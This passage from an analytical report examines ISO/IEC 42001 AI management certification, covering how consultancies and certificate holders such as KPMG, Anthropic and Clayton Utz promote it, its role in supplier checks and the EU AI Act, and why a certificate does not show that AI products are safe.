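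Accounting and financial services firms are the other noticeable group. They include KPMG, EY, Grant Thornton's Austrian firm, which announced its certification in APA-OTS's *Verantwortungsvolle KI* (2026), and the fund administrator IQ-EQ (2025). These firms mostly use AI in client work and are not known for selling AI products. Several companies in both groups, including Vocalbeats.AI, IQ-EQ and Aventra, already had ISO/IEC 27001 certificates to build on.

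The announcements come from Europe, North America, Australia, India and South-East Asia. In Italy, CSQA issued SMI Group the first certificate under Accredia's accreditation. The announcements do not show how countries or sectors rank, because companies choose whether to make them and search engines favour those in English. None of these examples involves a Chinese company, although China has the most management system certificates overall. Aventra's statement that Malaysia has a "single-digit" number of certified organisations is no more reliable than its worldwide figure.

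The survey's own sector data may not be much clearer. Certification bodies classify certificates by 39 industry codes, but in 2019 they could not assign 22% of ISO 9001 certificates to any code, according to Harmes-Liedtke. An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate can also be given a misleading code. The annex to EY S.p.A.'s certificate covers auditing and financial consulting, but Certiquality filed these activities under code 33, information technology. If other certifiers do the same, the official tables will overstate the IT industry's share of ISO/IEC 42001 certificates.

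## How consultancies, software firms and certificate holders promote the standard

The audit is the only thing an organisation has to buy to get an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate, but consultancies also sell preparation advice, software firms sell templates and record-keeping tools, and training companies such as NovelVista sell courses. Certificate holders promote the standard too, because their certificates are worth more if customers value them.

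ISMS.online, a compliance software company, sells a ready-made AI management system (AIMS) with draft policies, a risk register and a tool for producing the Statement of Applicability. Templates like these mostly help with stage 1 of the audit. Software can store the evidence for stage 2, but staff still have to follow the procedures.

ISMS.online, a software seller rather than a certification body, estimates that an initial audit costs £5,000 to more than £25,000 and that each yearly surveillance audit costs 30–50% of the initial fee. At those rates, an initial audit and two surveillance audits would cost £8,000 to £10,000 if the initial fee were £5,000, and £40,000 to £50,000 if it were £25,000. Staff time, consultants and software are extra.

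ISMS.online also says some organisations may not need certification, including very young startups and companies whose only AI is a supplier's chatbot. It then warns that the standard applies more widely than many assume, and suggests a gap analysis.

### KPMG as certifier, adviser and certificate holder

KPMG is a network of legally separate firms, and they play different roles.

| KPMG entity | Who certified it | What it sells |
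|---|---|---|
| KPMG AG (Switzerland) | – | Pre-audits, certification, gap analysis, AIMS design |
| KPMG International | Schellman | No services to clients |
| KPMG Canada | Schellman | Readiness checks, help with closing gaps, internal audits |
| KPMG Australia | BSI | Gap analysis, policy drafting, support before and after certification |

Of these four, only KPMG AG certifies other organisations. KPMG's brochure *ISO/IEC 42001:2023 Certification* (2026) describes the firm as an accredited certification body. The Swiss accreditation body, SAS, has accredited it, but the schemes listed on the KPMG certification website cover areas such as information security, data protection and electronic signatures. ISO/IEC 42001 appears there only as brochures to download. The list may be out of date, so a buyer who needs an accredited certificate should ask KPMG AG for proof that its accreditation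 covers this standard.

KPMG AG also advertises work that certifiers are not supposed to do. Its factsheet *ISO/IEC 42001:2023 Build trust in AI* (2025) offers to "design a tailored AIMS" (AI management system) and names the firm's head of certification as the contact. The consulting ban in ISO/IEC 17021-1 covers the certification body's whole legal entity, so KPMG AG could not design these systems and also issue accredited certificates for them. The factsheet may be loosely worded, or another KPMG firm may do the design work. DQS, by contrast, states that it does not design or implement its clients' systems.

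The Canadian and Australian firms don't have this problem, because they advise clients and leave certification to others. They use their own certificates as a selling point. KPMG Canada announced in August 2026 that certification had given it practical experience and insights to share with clients. In an interview, KPMG (2026) says the main lessons are that certification is not primarily a documentation exercise, and that companies should start with an inventory of their AI and build on their existing privacy and security functions. This is sensible advice, but a client could find most of it in the standard. KPMG Canada does not disclose details that would be harder to find elsewhere, such as how many hours the work took, which controls it excluded or what nonconformities the auditors recorded.

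KPMG International overstates what its certificate covers. It says in its announcement that member firms can use AI tools such as KPMG Workbench "knowing they meet internationally recognized standards", but Schellman certified the management system, not the tools. The certificate also belongs to KPMG International alone, so a client of a member firm needs to check whether that firm has its own, like the one SGS (2025) issued to KPMG in India.

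### Cedars Digital: separate adviser and certifier

Deloitte advised Cedars Digital, a Singaporean company that makes carbon accounting software, and SGS certified the company, according to Cedars Digital (2026). Deloitte and SGS are unrelated, so SGS did not have to judge its own advice, which is the separation the rules are meant to produce.

Both firms still helped to promote the result. The announcement quotes a Deloitte director on the growing need for such frameworks and an SGS representative who predicts that trustworthy AI will become "a key source of corporate competitiveness". Deloitte and SGS earn money when more companies seek certification, so neither quote is an independent opinion of the standard's value.

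### Does a certificate shorten customers' checks?

Large companies often spend months vetting a new software supplier. In a press release reproduced by LiveNews.co.nz, the Malaysian technology company Aventra claims that its certification lets clients "entirely bypass these multi-month vendor review cycles on day one". Aventra cannot promise this, because each customer decides whether to accept a certificate in place of its own checks.

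Microsoft's *Supplier Security & Privacy Assurance (SSPA) Program Guide* (2026) requires every supplier of AI systems to provide independent evidence that it meets the AI section of Microsoft's data protection requirements. A supplier can pay an assessor to check this, or avoid that assessment by submitting an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate.

The supplier must still declare every year that it meets all the requirements that apply to it, including those on AI. It may also need other certificates, for example if it handles payment cards. Microsoft can still order an independent assessment, for example after a data incident.

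An assessor's letter is the stricter of Microsoft's two options because it may not leave any problem unresolved, whereas a certification body can issue a certificate while minor nonconformities are still open. Microsoft requires a software supplier's ISO/IEC 27001 certificate to cover the service that Microsoft is buying, but the guide has no such condition for ISO/IEC 42001. In principle, a supplier could submit an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate that covers only its internal use of AI, although Microsoft's reviewers might reject it.

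The 2025 edition of Microsoft's *Supplier Security & Privacy Assurance (SSPA) Program Guide* required ISO/IEC 42001 certification from suppliers of "sensitive use" AI, such as credit scoring and medical diagnosis systems. Microsoft dropped that rule in March 2026, so the programme no longer requires any supplier to hold a certificate, although a certificate has become useful to more of them. Schellman's *Microsoft DPR v12* (2026) reports that Microsoft also stopped requiring suppliers to attack their own AI systems to find weaknesses before deployment.

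The evidence from public tenders is weaker. ISMS.online claims that certification is now a decisive factor in scoring bids for major US government contracts, but it names no contract. Precision Federal, a website for government contractors, says that certification is not a federal procurement requirement in 2026 and that a purely federal contractor does not need it. Both could be right if some agencies award points for a certificate without requiring one. BSI predicts in *ISO/IEC 27001 certified?* that procurement teams will come to expect ISO/IEC 42001 as they now expect ISO/IEC 27001. This is plausible, but BSI sells the audits and so has a commercial interest in the prediction.

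Simon Newcomb, head of AI at the Australian law firm Clayton Utz, is more modest about the certificate. He told So (2026), in *Clayton Utz secures ISO 42001 AI management certification in Australian first*, that clients increasingly ask how the firm manages the risks of AI, and that the certificate is "part of our answer". A certificate can probably settle some of a customer's questions about governance, but customers will still have to test a particular product to know how well it works.

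### Does it prepare a company for the EU AI Act?

The EU AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems to have a quality management system, among other things. Under Article 40, if a provider follows a harmonised standard, authorities presume that it meets the legal requirements the standard covers. This "presumption of conformity" makes it easier for providers to show that they comply. According to the European Commission, it applies only after the Commission has reviewed the standard and published a reference to it in the EU's Official Journal.

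ISMS.online calls ISO/IEC 42001 "the leading candidate" for this role, but the EU chose EN 18286, written by the European standards organisations CEN and CENELEC. According to Smith's *prEN 18286, Artificial Intelligence*, the Commission's AI Office signalled in May 2024 that ISO/IEC 42001 only partly matched the Act. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) describes EN 18286 as the first published standard in support of the Act. Digital Policy Alert, which tracks technology regulation, records that the reference to EN 18286 appeared in the Official Journal on 14 October 2026.

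Buyers could easily be confused because ISO/IEC 42001 is now also a European standard, EN ISO/IEC 42001:2026. "EN" means only that the European standards organisations have adopted it. The Estonian standards body's entry for it lists "None" under directives or regulations (EVS, 2026).

KPMG AG's brochure is unreliable about the EU AI Act. It presents certification as a practical basis for demonstrating compliance with the Act, which it describes as "upcoming" and due to enter into force in February 2025. KPMG published the brochure in July 2026, almost two years after the Act entered into force. February 2025 is when the Act's first prohibitions began to apply. KPMG was more careful in an earlier factsheet, which notes that the standard does not replace laws. DQS, which also sells certification, tells customers that an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate does not by itself confer compliance with the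 Act.

The best version of the sales claim is that the standard makes later compliance easier. A certified company should already have assigned responsibility for its AI, assessed the risks and kept records, and it can reuse this work. BSI considers ISO/IEC 42001 and EN 18286 aligned, but ISO/IEC 42001 is for governing AI across an organisation, while EN 18286 is for companies that put high-risk AI systems on the EU market. A certified company would still have to go through each requirement of EN 18286.

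Even EN 18286 covers only part of the Act, and CEN and CENELEC are developing other standards to go with it. A company gains the presumption of conformity by following a harmonised standard, whether or not it holds a certificate. A company concerned mainly with the Act's rules for high-risk systems would probably do better to start with EN 18286.

### The value of being first

ISMS.online and BSI both tell prospective customers that early adopters will gain a competitive advantage. Many certificate holders advertise that they were first at something:

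- KPMG (2025) announced that its US firm was "among first of the Big Four in the U.S.", the Big Four being the largest accounting networks: Deloitte, EY, KPMG and PwC.
- IBM called itself the first major open-source AI model developer to earn the certification.
- The consultancy AvISO claims to be the first UK consultancy with an accredited certificate, in AvISO's *We Passed* (2025).
- Clayton Utz (2026) announced that it was the first Australian law firm to be certified.

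These claims can all be true, because a company can choose a category small enough to be first in. KPMG International, for example, claims to be the first of the Big Four's international entities, a category with only three other members.

Broader claims are less reliable. The techpartner.news headline *KPMG Australia becomes world's first to achieve ISO AI certification* is wrong if it means the first certificate of any kind. SGS presented a certificate to AI Clearing, a construction monitoring company, in October 2023 (SGS, 2023), and KPMG Australia didn't assemble its certification team until February 2024. SGS audited AI Clearing against the final draft of the standard, so KPMG could argue that the earlier certificate doesn't count. More likely, KPMG Australia was the first organisation that BSI certified.

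An early certificate could still help a firm win business while its competitors don't have one, but that advantage may not last long. MinterEllison (2026), another Australian law firm, announced its own certification three months after Clayton Utz. BSI's two predictions are also in tension, because certification will no longer set a supplier apart if customers come to expect it from every supplier. Aventra, Cedars Digital and KPMG Canada do not mention any contracts won because of their certificates.

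Getting certified early also has drawbacks. BSI had to bring in an auditor from overseas for KPMG Australia's final assessment because the certification was so new. Early clients went through their audits before ISO/IEC 42006 came out.

### Does it show that AI is safe?

Auditors do not have to test any product, but the most ambitious claim is about the AI itself. KPMG Australia's consulting arm wrongly states in *Trusted AI ISO Certification* (2026) that certification builds trust "by ensuring that products and services are safe, reliable, and of good quality". IBM makes a milder claim, that its certification "validates that IBM Granite", its family of AI models, aligns with recognised practices for safe and responsible AI. This is closer to the truth because it refers to practices, but a reader could easily take it to mean that the auditors had approved the models.

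The distinction matters most for companies that build the most capable models. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, announced its certification on 13 January 2025. Schellman issued the certificate under its ANAB accreditation. According to Anthropic (2025), the certification provides independent validation that the company has "a comprehensive framework to identify, assess and mitigate potential risks". This reasonably describes the purpose of an AIMS, although "comprehensive" is Anthropic's own word.

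The announcement does not give the certificate's scope and refers readers to Anthropic's Trust Center, where the company publishes the certificate. Cloud Security Alliance's *STAR Registry Listing for Anthropic, PBC* (2025) gives no scope either. Readers therefore cannot tell from these two pages whether the certificate covers training new models, the products customers use, Anthropic's internal use of AI, or all three.

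Anthropic lists "rigorous testing and monitoring to verify systems behave as intended" as a key element of its framework. If the certificate covers that testing, it is evidence that Anthropic has a process for it and that auditors found the process working in the sample they examined. It is not evidence that the models passed the tests, or that the tests were good enough to detect the most serious problems.

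Those problems include a model that helps someone build a weapon or carry out a cyberattack, or one that acts against its developer's intentions. To judge such risks, an outsider would want to know what the model can do, how well its safeguards withstand attack and how much risk the developer will accept. ISO/IEC 42001 sets no limit on acceptable risk and leaves each organisation to choose its own criteria, so two AI developers with very different limits could both be certified.

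The certificate also applies to the company rather than to a model. Anthropic has released several models since January 2025, including Claude Opus 4.7, and the standard does not require an auditor to examine each one before release. Auditors may review how Anthropic handled a recent release during the yearly surveillance audit, but only if the release is within scope and they select it.

Anthropic presents the certification as an addition to its other safety work, such as its Responsible Scaling Policy, a public framework for governing the risks of its models. That policy and test results for particular models are better sources on frontier risks, but Anthropic writes most of that material itself, whereas an outside firm audited its management system.

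### Do good processes lead to safer products?

Defenders of the standard can reply that safe products depend on accountable processes. If nobody knows which AI systems a company uses or who is responsible for them, nobody will notice when one starts to fail. BSI argues that unclear ownership lets incidents go undetected. Kareem Sadek, who leads KPMG Canada's work on trusted AI, makes the same point: "Organizations cannot govern what they cannot see." A test shows how a model behaved on one occasion. A working AI management system should make a company repeat its tests and act on the results.

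This is a good argument for having such processes but a weaker one for certification, because a company can have good processes without a certificate. Defenders of certification need evidence that it improves how companies manage AI.

Companies that sell ISO/IEC 42001 services don't provide evidence that the standard improves AI governance. BSI cites figures showing that only 13% of companies have a policy to ensure human oversight of AI, and that recorded AI incidents rose from 149 in 2023 to 233 in 2024. These figures suggest that companies need better governance, but not that ISO/IEC 42001 provides it. ISMS.online claims that organisations with formal AI risk frameworks have fewer costly incidents, but gives no data.

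No independent study seems to have tested whether ISO/IEC 42001 certification changes how companies manage AI. One would be difficult because companies that already govern their AI well are more likely to apply and to pass. Researchers could compare newly certified companies with similar ones still waiting for their audits, and measure something outside the audit, such as how often their AI systems cause errors that reach customers.

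For now, the evidence comes mostly from certificate holders. KPMG Canada reports that it strengthened its risk assessments, monitoring and documentation while preparing for certification, but it also sells help with this work. Clayton Utz's account is more useful because the firm mainly sells legal advice, though it also benefits from looking well governed. The firm started from the Australian government's AI ethics principles, adapted them to legal work and turned them into specific actions and performance indicators. Its policy is that lawyers should base AI queries on reliable sources, check citations, take responsibility for the output and tell colleagues when they have used AI.

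Those are practical rules, since AI tools are known to sometimes invent legal citations. But Newcomb also told So that the auditor had found the firm to operate "at the highest levels of best practice". An ISO/IEC 42001 audit cannot establish that, because it only determines whether an organisation meets the requirements. Newcomb did not say how many of the rules were new, or whether the firm's lawyers now make fewer mistakes with AI.
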